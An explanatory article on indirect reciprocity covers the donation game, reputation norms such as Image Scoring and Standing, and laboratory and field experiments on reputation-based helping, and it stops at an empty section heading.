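# Indirect reciprocity: how reputations sustain cooperation among strangers

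## What is indirect reciprocity, and what does it explain?

Indirect reciprocity is cooperation based on reputation. A person who helps others earns a good reputation, and people who know of it are more willing to help that person, even if they have never dealt with each other. The idea comes from evolutionary biology and economics, and it explains why people help strangers they do not expect to meet again, even at a loss to themselves. Such help is puzzling because the strangers will have no chance to return it, and someone who accepted help but never gave any would seem bound to come out ahead.

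Yet willingness to help is common. In *Homo cooperans*, published in *Science*, Andre, Boneva and colleagues (2026) report that about two-thirds of 101,123 people in 125 countries chose to cooperate in an experiment. The University of Bonn (2026) puts the figure at 69 percent and says the country samples together represent 92 percent of the world's adults.

*Global Evidence on Cooperation*, an earlier working paper with 50,339 participants (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2025), describes the design. Interviewers paired each participant with an anonymous stranger from the same country and offered a choice between $100 and $70, adjusted to local prices. If both members of a pair took the $70, a charity that fights global warming would receive $400. In 114 countries participants had a chance of receiving real money, because the researchers drew one country by lot and carried out the choices of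 one in ten participants there. In the other countries the choice was hypothetical. The share who took the $70 ranged from 28 percent in Egypt to over 90 percent in Sweden, Iceland and Taiwan, and it exceeded half in 121 of the 125 countries. It is less clear how much countries really differ. Andre and colleagues note that a meta-analysis of more than 1,500 older experiments found no significant differences between societies, and they suspect this is because those experiments used different designs.

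None of this shows that reputation is the cause. The partner was anonymous, so giving up $30 couldn't improve a participant's reputation with them, though an interviewer did hear the answer. The sacrifice also achieved nothing unless the partner made it too, so a participant's guess about what others would do mattered a good deal. *Homo cooperans* attributes the decision to beliefs about others' cooperation, views about what one ought to do, and personal preferences. The survey measures how much cooperation there is to explain, and theorists use a simpler game to explain it.

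### The donation game

In the donation game, a donor can cooperate by paying a cost *c* to give a recipient a larger benefit *b*, or defect by refusing to help. If *b* is 3 and *c* is 1, a donor who cooperates loses 1 and the recipient gains 3, so their combined payoff rises by 2. If the donor defects, neither payoff changes.

The dilemma is easiest to see when two people, A and B, each play both roles at once. The table gives A's payoff.

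| | B helps | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **A helps** | *b* − *c* = 2 | −*c* = −1 |
| **A refuses** | *b* = 3 | 0 |

If B helps, A gets 3 by refusing and 2 by helping. If B refuses, A gets 0 by refusing and −1 by helping. Either way, refusing leaves A better off by exactly 1, the amount A would have given up by helping, and the same holds for B. So two players who care only about their own payoffs both refuse and get nothing, although each would have got 2 if both had helped. Helping can leave a player better off only through what happens after the encounter, and the kinds of reciprocity differ in who returns the help.

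### Direct, downstream and upstream reciprocity

Under direct reciprocity, I help you because you helped me. The best-known such strategy is Tit for Tat, which helps in the first round and then copies whatever the partner did last. Suppose the chance that the same two people will meet for another round is *w*. Against a Tit for Tat player, someone who always helps earns 2 a round for an average of 1/(1 − *w*) rounds, and someone who always refuses earns 3 once and then nothing. Always helping earns more when 2/(1 − *w*) is larger than 3, that is, when *w* is above one third. In general, *w* must be larger than *c*/*b*. For strangers who pass once in the street, *w* is far below this threshold.

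In downstream indirect reciprocity, a third party helps you because they saw or heard that you helped someone else. The same two people don't need to meet again. Direct reciprocity relies on one person's memory of a partner, while indirect reciprocity is based on the collective memory of a group, according to *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity*.

In upstream reciprocity, or paying it forward, I help you because someone helped me. Sigmund's *The basis of morality* (2015) gives the example of a person who holds a door open for the next person after someone held it for them. This behavior depends on the last encounter, regardless of who did the helping (Stevens and Duque, 2016). Experimenters have observed it, but Sigmund finds it harder to explain in theory. A person who accepts help and passes nothing on avoids the effort of helping, and no one withholds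 later help from them as a result. Downstream reciprocity does direct help away from such people, and researchers who say "indirect reciprocity" without qualification usually mean that form.

### One cycle, step by step

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chidi live in a large town. Ben needs help, and Ana can give it. A donor's rule for deciding whether to help, given the reputations involved, is called an action rule. Ana's is to help people with good reputations and refuse those with bad ones, which makes her a discriminator. She knows Ben has a good reputation, so she helps him, which lowers her payoff by 1 and raises his by 3.

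Chidi sees this, or hears of it from a neighbour. He has an assessment rule, which observers use to assign the donor a new reputation after the act. Under his rule, helping a good person is good, so Ana now has a good reputation with him. Some weeks later, Ana is in need and Chidi can help her. He is a discriminator too, so he gives up 1 and she gains 3. Ana is now 2 ahead without having met Ben again. Chidi is 1 down, as Ana was after helping Ben, and he depends on a fourth person having noticed what he did.

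If Ana had refused to help Ben, she would have saved 1, but Chidi would have judged her bad and refused to help her, so she would have ended with nothing.

A short calculation suggests that Ana was not merely lucky that Chidi came along. Suppose that in each round a person is as likely to be a recipient as a donor, and that a reputation changes only when its holder acts as a donor. Then a person gets, on average, one turn as recipient before the next turn as donor. If everyone else is a discriminator, a good reputation brings one extra benefit over that time, worth 3, and costs 1 to earn. Now suppose that donors know a recipient's reputation only with probability *q*, and otherwise assume it is good. A good reputation is then worth 3*q*, since a bad one does harm only when donors know of it, and helping is worthwhile if *q* is above one third. This agrees with Sigmund's general condition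 that *q* must exceed *c*/*b*, which has the same form as the condition for direct reciprocity, with the chance of knowing a reputation in place of the chance of meeting again.

Indirect reciprocity depends on information about how people have treated others. Few people see most of what their neighbours do, so they rely on talk. Sigmund repeats a colleague's remark that direct reciprocity requires a face and indirect reciprocity requires a name. He also reports the suggestion that the need to exchange news about other people helped drive the evolution of language. When he wrote his essay, researchers had documented few cases of indirect reciprocity in other species.

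### Social norms and their orders

A social norm consists of an action rule and an assessment rule. In the simplest models, a reputation is either good or bad, but many assessment rules are still possible because observers can take more or less information into account. *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity* sorts these rules into orders by the information they use.

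| Order | What the new reputation depends on | Possible rules |
|---|---|---|
| First | the donor's act | 4 |
| Second | the act and the recipient's reputation | 16 |
| Third | the act, the recipient's reputation and the donor's own earlier reputation | 256 |

The number of possible rules depends on how many situations a rule has to cover. A third-order rule labels the donor good or bad for each combination of act, recipient reputation and donor reputation. Each of these has two possible values, so there are eight combinations and 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Each order includes the rules of the orders below it, since a rule need not use all the available information.

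First-, second- and third-order rules can lead to different judgments of the same refusal. Suppose Ana has a bad reputation and Chidi refuses to help her. With a first-order rule, an observer considers only the refusal. Under Image Scoring, the first-order rule by which helping is good and refusing is bad, Chidi loses his good reputation even though he did what a discriminator should do. This was an early problem for the theory. With a second-order rule, the observer can also consider Ana's reputation and treat the refusal as justified defection, which leaves Chidi's reputation unharmed. A third-order rule may also depend on Chidi's previous reputation, so that the same refusal is acceptable from a person with a good reputation but not from one with a bad reputation. The leading eight are third-order norms that keep cooperation high and stable when everyone agrees on each person's reputation.

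People make mistakes in applying any of these rules. Modellers describe the commonest kind with an assessment error, the probability μ that an observer assigns the opposite of the reputation that the rule prescribes. Let *R* be 1 where the rule prescribes "good" and 0 where it prescribes "bad". The chance that the donor in fact ends up good is then

(1 − μ)*R* + μ(1 − *R*).

When μ is 0.05, a deed that should earn a good reputation does so 95% of the time, and a deed that should earn a bad reputation earns a good one 5% of the time. Donors can also err, for instance by failing to give help they meant to give.

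The harm an error does depends on whether everyone shares it. Under public assessment, everyone always agrees on each person's reputation, so the whole town shares any mistake about Ana. Under private assessment, each person holds their own opinion, so Chidi may think Ana is good while his neighbour thinks she is bad. If Chidi then helps Ana, his neighbour may think worse of him. Public assessment is much easier to analyse, and most of the classic results assume it, including those on the leading eight.

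### When is a norm stable?

A norm that works when everyone follows it may still collapse if a few people can do better by breaking it. Theorists therefore ask whether it is evolutionarily stable, meaning that no rare alternative strategy can invade once everyone follows it. Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, use a strict version of this test, in which a tiny minority that behaves differently in a very large population must earn less than the majority. Under public assessment, theorists need to consider only people who act differently, since one person cannot change how the community judges.

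For example, suppose everyone is a discriminator, *b* = 3, *c* = 1 and μ = 0.05, and the community judges by Simple Standing, the second-order rule under which only refusing a good recipient is bad. Because everyone follows the norm, only errors produce bad reputations, and 95 percent of people have good reputations at any time. Over one turn as donor and one as recipient, a discriminator on average receives help worth 2.85 and gives up 0.95, a gain of 1.90.

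A lone person in this population who always refuses to help gives up nothing, but has a good reputation less than a tenth of the time and gains about 0.29. Someone who helps only people with bad reputations gains slightly less. Someone who helps everybody has as good a reputation as the discriminators and gains 1.85. All three gain less than the discriminators' 1.90, so the norm is stable at these values.

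Someone who always refuses to help does far worse than a discriminator, but someone who always helps does only 0.05 worse, which is what they lose by helping the few people with bad reputations. Only this small difference favours discriminators over unconditional helpers here. If the population drifted from discriminators to unconditional helpers, nothing would hold back people who never help.

### How the idea developed

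Charles Darwin observed in *The Descent of Man* that praise and blame do much to motivate people to help others. The modern theory begins with direct reciprocity. Trivers (1971), in *The evolution of reciprocal altruism*, modelled how natural selection can work against cheaters who take help without returning it, and applied the model to cleaning partnerships between species, to warning cries in birds and to human beings.

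The biologist Richard Alexander named indirect reciprocity. In *Darwinism and Human Affairs* (1979), as Sigmund recounts, he distinguished between rewards that come from the person helped and rewards that come from others or from society at large. In *The Biology of Moral Systems* (1987), he held that moral systems are systems of indirect reciprocity, in which the members of a group constantly assess and reassess one another. His concept also included the benefit a helper gains when the whole group succeeds in competition with other groups, which Sigmund says the term no longer usually covers.

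In *The Economics of Rights, Cooperation and Welfare* (1986), the economist Robert Sugden worked out the idea of standing. People lose their good standing if they refuse to help someone in good standing, but not if they refuse someone who isn't. Later second-order rules developed from this idea.

The first formal results on the indirect form were discouraging. Alexander had suggested that help might travel in a circle, with A helping B, B helping C and C helping A. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson analysed such circles in 1989 and, in Sigmund's account, found them fragile, because help returns to the giver through other people, any one of whom can break the circle. Alexander also suggested that C might see A help B and then help A, who later helps C. That sequence works, but it ends in direct reciprocity between A and C, and C watches in order to choose a good partner.

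Economists reached a more hopeful answer using a different approach. In *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, Kandori (1992) proved a folk theorem, which in game theory is a result about the outcomes self-interested players can sustain over many rounds. He showed that a community can achieve any mutually beneficial outcome if each member carries a label, such as a reputation, membership or licence, that changes systematically as people act.

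Nowak and Sigmund (1998) took the decisive step for evolutionary theory in *Evolution of indirect reciprocity by image scoring*. They removed the second meeting from Alexander's sequence: C sees A help B and later helps A, whether or not A and C ever meet again. Selection acting on individuals could still favour strategies that direct help towards those who have helped others. Most later models keep this framework, though Sigmund himself has described models that separate indirect reciprocity from direct reciprocity and group life as artificial devices, useful for thought experiments but far from reality.

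## Do people help others for the sake of their reputation?

Many people help others partly for the sake of their reputation, but some help even when it cannot improve their reputation. Studies often conflate three claims that need separate evidence. The first is that people help more when others are watching (the audience effect). The second is that those who help others later get more help from people they never helped (third-party reward). The third is that people help because they expect this reward.

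Ana might help Ben only because Chidi is watching, and Chidi might never do anything for her. Chidi might also reward Ana for help she gave without thinking about who would hear of it. Evolutionary models of indirect reciprocity depend on third parties rewarding helpers, since otherwise helping brings no net benefit. They don't require people to help for the sake of their reputation, because a strategy that benefits its followers can spread whatever their motives.

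### Rewarding people who have helped others

*Cooperation through image scoring in humans* (Wedekind and Milinski, 2000) reports the first experimental test of indirect reciprocity. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* (Milinski, 2016) describes the design. Eight groups of ten Swiss students played under pseudonyms for six rounds. In each round, every student acted once as donor and once as recipient, with partners drawn at random. A donor could give up 2 Swiss francs so that the recipient got 4. The researchers told the students that no recipient could repay a donor directly. Each donor saw all of the recipient's earlier choices before deciding.

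The researchers gave each student an image score, which rose by one point with each gift and fell by one with each refusal. In seven of the eight groups, recipients who got money had higher scores on average than recipients who got nothing. Students who seldom gave kept their gifts for people with very high scores.

In *Social status and group norms* (2006), Seinen and Schram used a game with more than six rounds and showed donors the recipient's last six decisions. Many donors again gave according to the recipient's record. They also developed standards for how often a person should have helped in the past. These standards were similar within a group but differed between groups playing the same game, so a record that earned help in one group might have led to a refusal in another.

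Neither experiment can show why donors gave, because every choice went on the donor's own record. If Chidi helps Ana after seeing that she helped Ben, he may be rewarding her or he may be improving his own score. Seinen and Schram found signs of both motives, since a substantial share of their donors also took their own score into account.

In *Indirect reciprocity and strategic reputation building in an experimental helping game*, Engelmann and Fischbacher (2009) separated helping to reward others from helping to build a reputation. Eighty students in Zurich played in five sessions of 16. In each of 80 rounds, the computer paired them at random, and the donor could pay 6 points to give the recipient 15. Each player's score, the number of times they had helped in their last five turns as donor, was public for half of the game and hidden for the other half. Donors with hidden scores could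 still reward recipients whose scores were public, but they could not build a reputation themselves.

The table shows how often donors helped.

| | Recipient's score public | Recipient's score hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Donor's score public** | 74% | 69% |
| **Donor's score hidden** | 37% | 32% |

Donors whose scores were hidden could gain nothing by helping, yet they helped more often when the recipient had a better score. This is the clearest laboratory evidence for third-party reward. The relation between score and help was positive in all five sessions, which would happen about one time in 32 if donors ignored the recipient's score.

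The 32 percent in the bottom right corner needs a different explanation, because neither player could see the other's record in those rounds. Donors had no good record to reward and no reputation to build. Engelmann and Fischbacher suggest that some people are simply generous or like to increase the total payoff. They add that players may have wanted to look good to the experimenters, who could see every choice. Earlier work had shown that people give less to strangers when the experimenter can't trace the gift to them.

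### Helping to earn a good score

Donors with public scores helped about twice as often as donors with hidden ones, whatever they knew about the recipient. This alone is an audience effect, and people might help more when observed out of embarrassment or habit. But the returns to each score show that the players' behaviour was more calculated than that.

A player is the donor in half of the rounds, so someone who helps at four out of five opportunities gives up 6 points in two rounds out of five, an average of 2.4 points a round. Engelmann and Fischbacher report the net return from keeping each public score, from which one can infer how often players with that score received help.

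| Public score (out of 5) | Cost per round | Chance of receiving help | Net return per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 16% | 0.57 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 30% | 1.03 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 43% | 1.39 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 64% | 2.42 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 66% | 1.92 |

Raising a score from 3 to 4 costs a player an extra 0.6 points a round and brings in about 1.6. Going from 4 to a perfect score costs another 0.6 and brings in almost nothing more. A score of 4 earned the most in every session, and it was the most common public score. Players became more likely to help when their public score fell below 4 and less likely when it rose above 4. When scores were hidden, the most common score was 0 and players did not adjust in this way. Embarrassment alone would give no one a reason to help less after a perfect run, so the pattern is good evidence that many players helped because they expected to gain from it.

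The players differed a great deal. Twenty of the 80 never helped while their score was hidden but helped several times once it was public. A fifth of the players helped no more often in public than in private. Nearly half of all players, 39, clearly gave more to recipients with better scores, including eight of the 20 who helped only in public.

That left 12 players, or 15 percent, who helped only to keep up their own score and paid no attention to anyone else's. Players of roughly this kind earned the most. Those who at least doubled their helping when their score was public, and did not reward others, earned 1.23 times the average for their session. Indirect reciprocity relies on people who reward good records, but those who did so and paid little or no attention to their own score earned the least, 0.69 times the average. Engelmann and Fischbacher argue that if players with higher payoffs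 had more successors, those who looked after only their own score would take over and then undermine cooperation. The theorists Leimar and Hammerstein had predicted such an invasion in 2001.

Milinski describes another test of motive, by Semmann and colleagues, in which players always had an audience but could not always benefit from a good reputation. Groups of six alternated between a group project, in which each player could contribute to a common pot, and a helping game. Each player had one pseudonym that carried over into the helping game, where others could reward or refuse them, and another that appeared only in the group project. Ten groups played the project for ten rounds under the name that carried over and then for five rounds under the other. Ten more groups used the names in the opposite order. Players contributed much more under the name that carried over, whichever came first.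 Since they used a pseudonym either way, the difference came from whether the name would be useful to them later.

### Paying it forward

In December 2012 a customer at a drive-through coffee shop in Winnipeg paid for the next customer's order, starting a chain of gifts that reached 228 people. Reputation can't easily explain the chain, since the drivers were strangers who would soon leave. In *Transient nature of cooperation by pay-it-forward reciprocity*, Horita, Takezawa and colleagues (2016) tested whether such chains last when the same people decide repeatedly.

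In one experiment, 131 students at Hokkaido University played two games in groups of 17 or 19, each making up to 45 decisions per game. A donor received 10 yen, about 8 US cents, and could keep it or give it to a recipient, who would then get 20 yen. In the pay-it-forward game, donors knew only how the previous person had treated them. In the reputation game, they knew how the recipient had treated someone else. Students received a new three-letter name after every decision, so no one could repay a particular person.

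| | Pay-it-forward game | Reputation game |
|---|---|---|
| **Helped, over all decisions** | 42% | 62% |
| **Helped after learning of a gift** | 42% | 71% |
| **Helped after learning of a refusal** | 42% | 47% |

Students paid kindness forward in the first two rounds. After that, a student who had received a gift was no more likely to give than one who had not. The help that remained came mostly from students whom the researchers had identified as generous with a questionnaire a month or two earlier. Their odds of helping were about 7.5 times those of more selfish students. In the reputation game, disposition made no significant difference. Selfish students helped too, as one would expect if they helped to get something in return. Helping in that game dropped in the final round, when donors at the end of a chain knew that no one was left to judge them.

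Earlier experiments that found people paying kindness forward usually asked for a single decision, so their results are consistent with the first two rounds in Hokkaido. Other experiments found that paying forward lasted in fixed circles of three or four people, where a gift may well return to the giver. The amounts in Hokkaido were tiny, and larger gifts might inspire more lasting gratitude. But the same students, playing for the same stakes, kept helping on the basis of reputation throughout.

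### Reputation outside the laboratory

People in laboratory games know they are being studied, and experimenters usually exclude much of what people rely on in everyday life, including conversation and shared group identity. In *Helping in humans and other animals*, Bshary and Raihani (2017) criticize researchers for designing such experiments to fit the assumptions of models, when models should draw on real-life data. Field studies avoid some of these problems but give researchers less control.

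In the best-known field experiment, *Powering Up with Indirect Reciprocity in a Large-Scale Field Experiment* (2014), Yoeli and colleagues worked with a California electricity company that wanted customers to accept a switch on their air conditioners. On days of very high demand, the company could use the switch to reduce cooling and lower the risk of blackouts. Everyone on the grid benefits, but the people who join bear the discomfort.

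The researchers delivered letters to residents of 15 homeowners' associations and posted sign-up sheets in shared places, usually beside the mailboxes. Some sheets asked for a name and flat number, and others for a code that hid the resident's identity. The residents did not know they were in an experiment. Of the 1,408 who received the main version of the letter, 3.0 percent signed up where the sheet was anonymous and 8.8 percent where it showed names. The company had been offering $25 for joining, which the researchers estimated raised sign-ups by only 0.9 percentage points. If the effect grew in proportion to the payment, the company would have needed to pay $174 to match the effect of visible names.

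Making names visible raised sign-ups more where neighbours were more likely to matter to one another. Sign-ups rose from 2.4 to 9.9 percent among homeowners, but only from 4.5 to 5.9 percent among renters, an increase that could be due to chance. They rose from 4.8 to 11.4 percent in blocks of flats, but only from 2.4 to 3.8 percent in houses. This suggests that residents cared about their reputation with particular people. Owners and renters differ in many other ways, though controlling for ethnicity, past electricity use and missed payments did not weaken the pattern.

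A further 1,005 residents received a letter that did not present the scheme as a public good. Among them, visible names raised sign-ups only from 6.1 to 8.6 percent. Yoeli and colleagues treat this smaller effect as a sign that reputation was at work, because joining earns no credit if neighbours don't see it as a service to everyone. If so, appealing to the public good should have raised sign-ups on the named sheets, but these were almost the same with either letter. The effects differed because sign-ups on the anonymous sheets were lower when the letter appealed to the public good. The difference between the two effects was also only marginally significant.

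The more basic objection is that the researchers counted only signatures, and did not record whether neighbours later did more for people whose names were on the sheet. The experiment shows that people in a real community act as if their reputation matters, but not that third parties reward them. The residents' concern could be a habit from other settings or a dislike of looking selfish. A named sheet also tells residents which of their neighbours have already joined, so some may have followed a friend. Romano, Saral and Wu (2021), in *Direct and indirect reciprocity among individuals and groups*, find the same gap in the wider literature. People are more helpful when there are signs that others can identify them, but it is unclear whether the reason is concern for reputation, beliefs about how others will behave or the prospect of meeting again.

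Some evidence suggests that making contributions visible increases them only where others act on what they see. *Powering Up* describes an experiment in the United States that linked a group project to a series of two-person games, so that people could treat a partner according to what that partner had contributed. Contributions were high, but when researchers repeated the experiment with students in Romania, visibility had no such effect because the students did not penalise those who had contributed little.

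Third-party reward does occur outside the laboratory. In a study of daily life that Romano and colleagues review, people who had heard good gossip about someone were more inclined to help that person. *Evidence of direct and indirect reciprocity in network-structured economic games* (Redhead, Gervais and colleagues, 2024) reports the fullest field data, from four rural communities in Colombia. The researchers showed 496 people photographs of the other adults in their community. Each participant had coins worth about $5 to $8 and could keep them or place them on the photographs of others. In a second game they could take coins from other people, and in a third they could pay 1,000 pesos to reduce someone's earnings by 4,000. Participants also marked the people they thought especially generous or selfish.

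No one learned who had given to them or taken from them, so the players, like the donors with hidden scores in Zurich, had little chance to improve their reputations. They still gave more to people whom the community as a whole considered generous. The correlation between a reputation for generosity and receiving coins was between 0.50 and 0.66 in the four communities, after controlling for how each pair of people regarded each other. People with generous reputations also lost fewer coins in the taking game. Players more often paid to punish people with selfish reputations, except in the smallest community, where hardly anyone punished.

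Some results did not match the predictions. In three communities, people did not take more from those with selfish reputations, and in one, people with generous reputations were more likely to be punished. In two communities, many people had reputations for both generosity and selfishness, which means their neighbours disagreed about them.

The study is correlational, so it can't show that reputation caused the gifts. Its model did not control for wealth or kinship, and a well-connected person with many relatives might both receive coins and be thought generous because of those connections. The players' comments give some support to a causal reading. Many explained their choices aloud, and some said they had taken coins from wealthy people they considered stingy and spared those in need.

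### Choosing partners

A reputation for generosity could also benefit people by attracting partners. Giardini, Balliet and colleagues (2021), in *Four Puzzles of Reputation-Based Cooperation*, contrast this explanation, called competitive altruism or reputation-based partner choice, with indirect reciprocity. Models of indirect reciprocity assign partners at random, and the donor decides only whether to help. In models of partner choice, people compare potential partners and pick the best they can get, so each has a reason to appear more generous than the others.

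In the game with a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, suppose Chidi wants a partner with whom he will exchange help many times. If he picks Ana, who he knows helps people, each of them gains 2 a round. If he picks someone who never helps, he loses 1 in the first round and gains nothing after he stops helping. He chooses Ana because it is good for him, not to reward her for helping Ben. Under indirect reciprocity, he gives up 1 to help her and has to hope that a fourth person notices. Because picking a generous partner requires no sacrifice, partner choice accounts for a puzzling result from Zurich, where people who rewarded others without minding their own score earned the least.

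Some fish respond to reputation in this way. Cleaner wrasse eat parasites off larger reef fish, but they prefer to bite off the protective mucus, which harms the customer. Bshary and Raihani report that customers with several cleaners within reach leave after a bite and go to another, while those with only one cleaner chase it. Arriving customers watch how a cleaner treats its current customer and invite it to clean them only if it behaves well. Cleaners in turn bite less when other fish are watching, which is an audience effect, but no fish gives anything up to reward a cleaner.

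If a good reputation helps people only by attracting partners, it should bring no benefit when a computer draws the pairs. In the experiments in Switzerland and Japan, players couldn't choose their partners, yet those with good records still received more help. Partner choice therefore can't be the whole explanation of third-party reward. One could reply that people acquired a liking for generous company where they could choose their partners, and brought it to the laboratory. The Zurich results can't rule this out, since a donor whose score is hidden may still help a generous stranger out of that liking.

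When people can choose, the field evidence mostly fits both indirect reciprocity and partner choice. The Colombian players were free to put their coins on any photograph, and Redhead and colleagues interpret the gifts to generous people as evidence of both. A Californian homeowner who signs the sheet may hope for favours from the whole building or want to be a neighbour people seek out. *No good deed goes unpunished*, a review of the social costs of generosity, concludes from laboratory studies that the chance to attract partners is probably an important reason why unrelated people cooperate. The two mechanisms may also work together. *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* argues for such a combination, in response to models where cooperation repeatedly rises and collapses.

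A cleaner test would keep everyone's record visible and vary only whether the audience can choose partners. If people compete for partners, they should give more when the audience can choose, and they should care how their record compares with other people's. In the Zurich experiment, where nobody could choose partners, players settled for a score of 4 out of 5 because it was good enough.

Indirect reciprocity and partner choice also differ in what a reputation should be about. Under indirect reciprocity, people only need to know whether someone has helped those who deserved it. People choosing a partner also want to know whether that person is good at the work. Giardini and colleagues cite research in Dominica and Peru in which a reputation for economic competence affected cooperation in more areas of life than a reputation for helpfulness did. This favours partner choice, although the way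 people there produced goods explains much of the result.

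## Why is it not enough to count good deeds?

The simplest way to track someone's reputation is to count how often they have helped and how often they have refused. Nowak and Sigmund (1998) built their model of indirect reciprocity on this method, called image scoring, in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring* and *The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*. The count leaves out whom a person refused, and in the donation game this omission is enough to undo cooperation.

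### Scores, thresholds and cycles

In the model, every player starts with a score of 0. A donor's score rises by one each time they help and falls by one each time they refuse, while the recipient's score stays the same. Each player has a threshold *k* and helps only recipients whose score is at least *k*. Scores in the simulations ran from −5 to +5, so a player with a threshold of −5 helped everyone and one with a threshold of +6 helped no one. A player with a threshold of 0 helps newcomers, who have no record yet, and refuses anyone who has refused more often than they have helped.

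The first simulation began with 100 players who had random thresholds. Helping gave the recipient a benefit of 1 at a cost of 0.1 to the donor. Each generation had 125 random pairings of donor and recipient, so a player took part 2.5 times on average. Players then had offspring in proportion to their payoffs, and the offspring inherited the threshold but not the score. After 166 generations everyone had a threshold of 0, and cooperation was established.

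Cooperation did not last once Nowak and Sigmund allowed mutation, giving each offspring a one-in-a-thousand chance of a random new threshold. Over ten million generations, the population went through repeated cycles. Discriminators with thresholds of 0 or −1 slowly gave way to players with thresholds of −4 or −5, who help almost anybody. Players who help almost nobody then spread at their expense, until discriminators came back. Cooperation lasted much longer when the simulation left out unconditional helpers, because the most generous players were the ones who let defectors in.

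Cooperation also depended on how much donors could learn about recipients. In another set of runs, only the recipient and about ten randomly chosen onlookers updated the donor's score after each act. Ten onlookers are half of a group of 20 but only a tenth of a group of 100. Over the long run, cooperative players, those with thresholds of 0 or below, made up 90 percent of the population in groups of 20, 47 percent in groups of 50 and 18 percent in groups of 100.

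### How much donors need to know

A simpler version of the model, in which reputations are either good or bad, shows how often donors must know recipients' reputations for cooperation to last. As in the earlier example, a person is equally likely to be a donor or a recipient in each round. A donor knows the recipient's reputation with probability *q* and otherwise assumes it is good. A lone defector among discriminators saves *c* on each turn as donor but, once their reputation is bad, loses *b* on a fraction *q* of turns as recipient. The defector therefore does worse in the long run if *q* > *c*/*b*.

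Nowak and Sigmund point out that this closely resembles Hamilton's rule, under which natural selection favours helping relatives when their degree of relatedness exceeds *c*/*b*. In indirect reciprocity, acquaintance takes the place of relatedness.

The calculation ignores the time before a defector's first turn as donor, when they still have an unearned good reputation. Cooperation therefore also requires lives long enough for people to identify defectors. The average number of rounds per life must exceed (*bq* + *c*)/(*bq* − *c*). With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, that means more than two rounds if donors always know the recipient's reputation, more than five if they know it half the time, and more than eleven if they know it 40 percent of the time. If they know it only a third of the time, no number of rounds is enough.

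These conditions protect discriminators from defectors but not from unconditional helpers. When there are no defectors and no errors, nobody gets a bad reputation, so discriminators and unconditional helpers behave alike and earn the same. Their shares then drift at random, and defectors can profit if discriminators become too rare.

Nowak and Sigmund worked out one consequence of this in a model where everyone lives for exactly two rounds and acts as both donor and recipient in each. With the same benefit and cost, defectors cannot spread if discriminators make up more than two thirds of the population, and they take over if discriminators make up less than half. Between these limits, defectors spread at first by exploiting the unconditional helpers, then run out of people to exploit and die out, leaving a larger share of discriminators than before. A society is therefore safer when defectors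 try to invade it often, because each failed invasion raises the share of discriminators again before drift has carried it too low.

### The scoring dilemma

Bad reputations do arise in practice, and then discriminators face a dilemma. Suppose Ana has a bad reputation and asks Chidi, a discriminator, for help. If he refuses, he saves 1 but loses his good reputation, so the next discriminator he asks for help will refuse him and he will miss out on 3. Punishing Ana therefore leaves him 2 worse off than an unconditional helper, who would have given up 1 and received 3 later.

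The problem is more general than this example. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2020) point out in *Indirect Reciprocity with Simple Records* that under Image Scoring the recipient's reputation has no effect on the donor's future. Chidi gives up as much to help Ana as to help Ben, and his score rises by the same amount. So if he is better off helping one, he is better off helping both, and the same goes for refusing. He can treat them differently without losing out only if helping and refusing are worth exactly the same to him, and then he has no reason to prefer either.

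Leimar and Hammerstein raised this objection in 2001, when they predicted that players who consider only their own score would take over. In Nowak and Sigmund's earlier simulations, players helped in 55 to 80 percent of encounters when they could consider both their own score and the recipient's, but in fewer than one in a thousand when they could consider only their own.

Panchanathan and Boyd (2003), in *A tale of two defectors*, then added errors to the model. They found that Image Scoring could no longer support indirect reciprocity, but a rule based on standing, which excuses people for refusing to help those in bad standing, still could.

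### What errors do

Suppose that everyone is a discriminator, that the whole community agrees on each person's reputation, and that each judgment is wrong with probability μ. Let *h* be the share of people with good reputations. A donor meets a good recipient with probability *h*, helps, and ends up good unless there is an error. With probability 1 − *h* the donor meets a bad recipient, refuses, and ends up good only if there is an error. Once the share has settled,

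*h* = *h*(1 − μ) + (1 − *h*)μ.

Multiplying out gives 2μ*h* = μ, so *h* = 1/2. Half the population has a bad reputation no matter how rare errors are, as long as they happen at all.

Counting good deeds is not enough because mistakes spread. If people wrongly judge Ben to be bad, the next donor he meets refuses him and becomes bad, and so does whoever refuses that donor. Mistakes in a person's favour spread in the same way, and the two kinds balance when half the people are good. A smaller error rate, μ, only slows the decline. If everyone starts out good, the share of good people falls to three quarters after about 7 turns as donor when μ is 0.05, after 34 turns when it is 0.01 and after about 350 when it is 0.001.

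So donors refuse half of all requests, even though no one in the town is selfish. Over one turn as donor and one as recipient, a person receives help worth 1.5 on average and gives up 0.5. The gain of 1 is half of what they would get if everyone helped, and well below the 1.90 that discriminators gain under Simple Standing with 5 percent errors. People also can't judge character from a bad reputation here, since everyone follows the same rule.

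When μ is 0.05, an unconditional helper who joins this town has a good reputation 95 percent of the time and gains 1.85, so unconditional helpers will spread. The table shows what happens as they replace discriminators, and how a lone defector would do at each point.

| Share of discriminators (the rest help everyone) | Discriminator's gain | Unconditional helper's gain | Lone defector's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
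| 100% | 1.00 | 1.85 | 0.15 |
| 60% | 1.84 | 1.91 | 1.29 |
| 37% | 1.94 | 1.94 | 1.94 |
| 20% | 2.00 | 1.97 | 2.43 |

Discriminators help good recipients, as unconditional helpers do, and refuse bad ones, as defectors do, so their payoff always lies between those of the other two strategies. Brandt and Sigmund (2005), in *Indirect Reciprocity, Image-Scoring and Moral Hazard*, prove this for errors in which donors fail to give help they intended. The discriminators' lead over defectors equals the unconditional helpers' lead over defectors multiplied by the share of encounters in which discriminators help.

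Without errors, the share of discriminators fell only by chance, but with errors, selection pushes it down from 100 percent to 37 percent, where defectors do as well as everyone else. If chance then takes it slightly lower, defectors get the highest payoff and take over.

Fishman had found that a mixture of discriminators and unconditional helpers could resist defectors if everybody played the same fixed number of rounds. Brandt and Sigmund reply that this may describe a laboratory game, but that in nature people enter a population at different times and don't all act at once. In their model, where people of different ages mix, defectors win whatever the distribution of lifespans, even if discriminators distrust people they know nothing about.

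### Can simple scoring be repaired?

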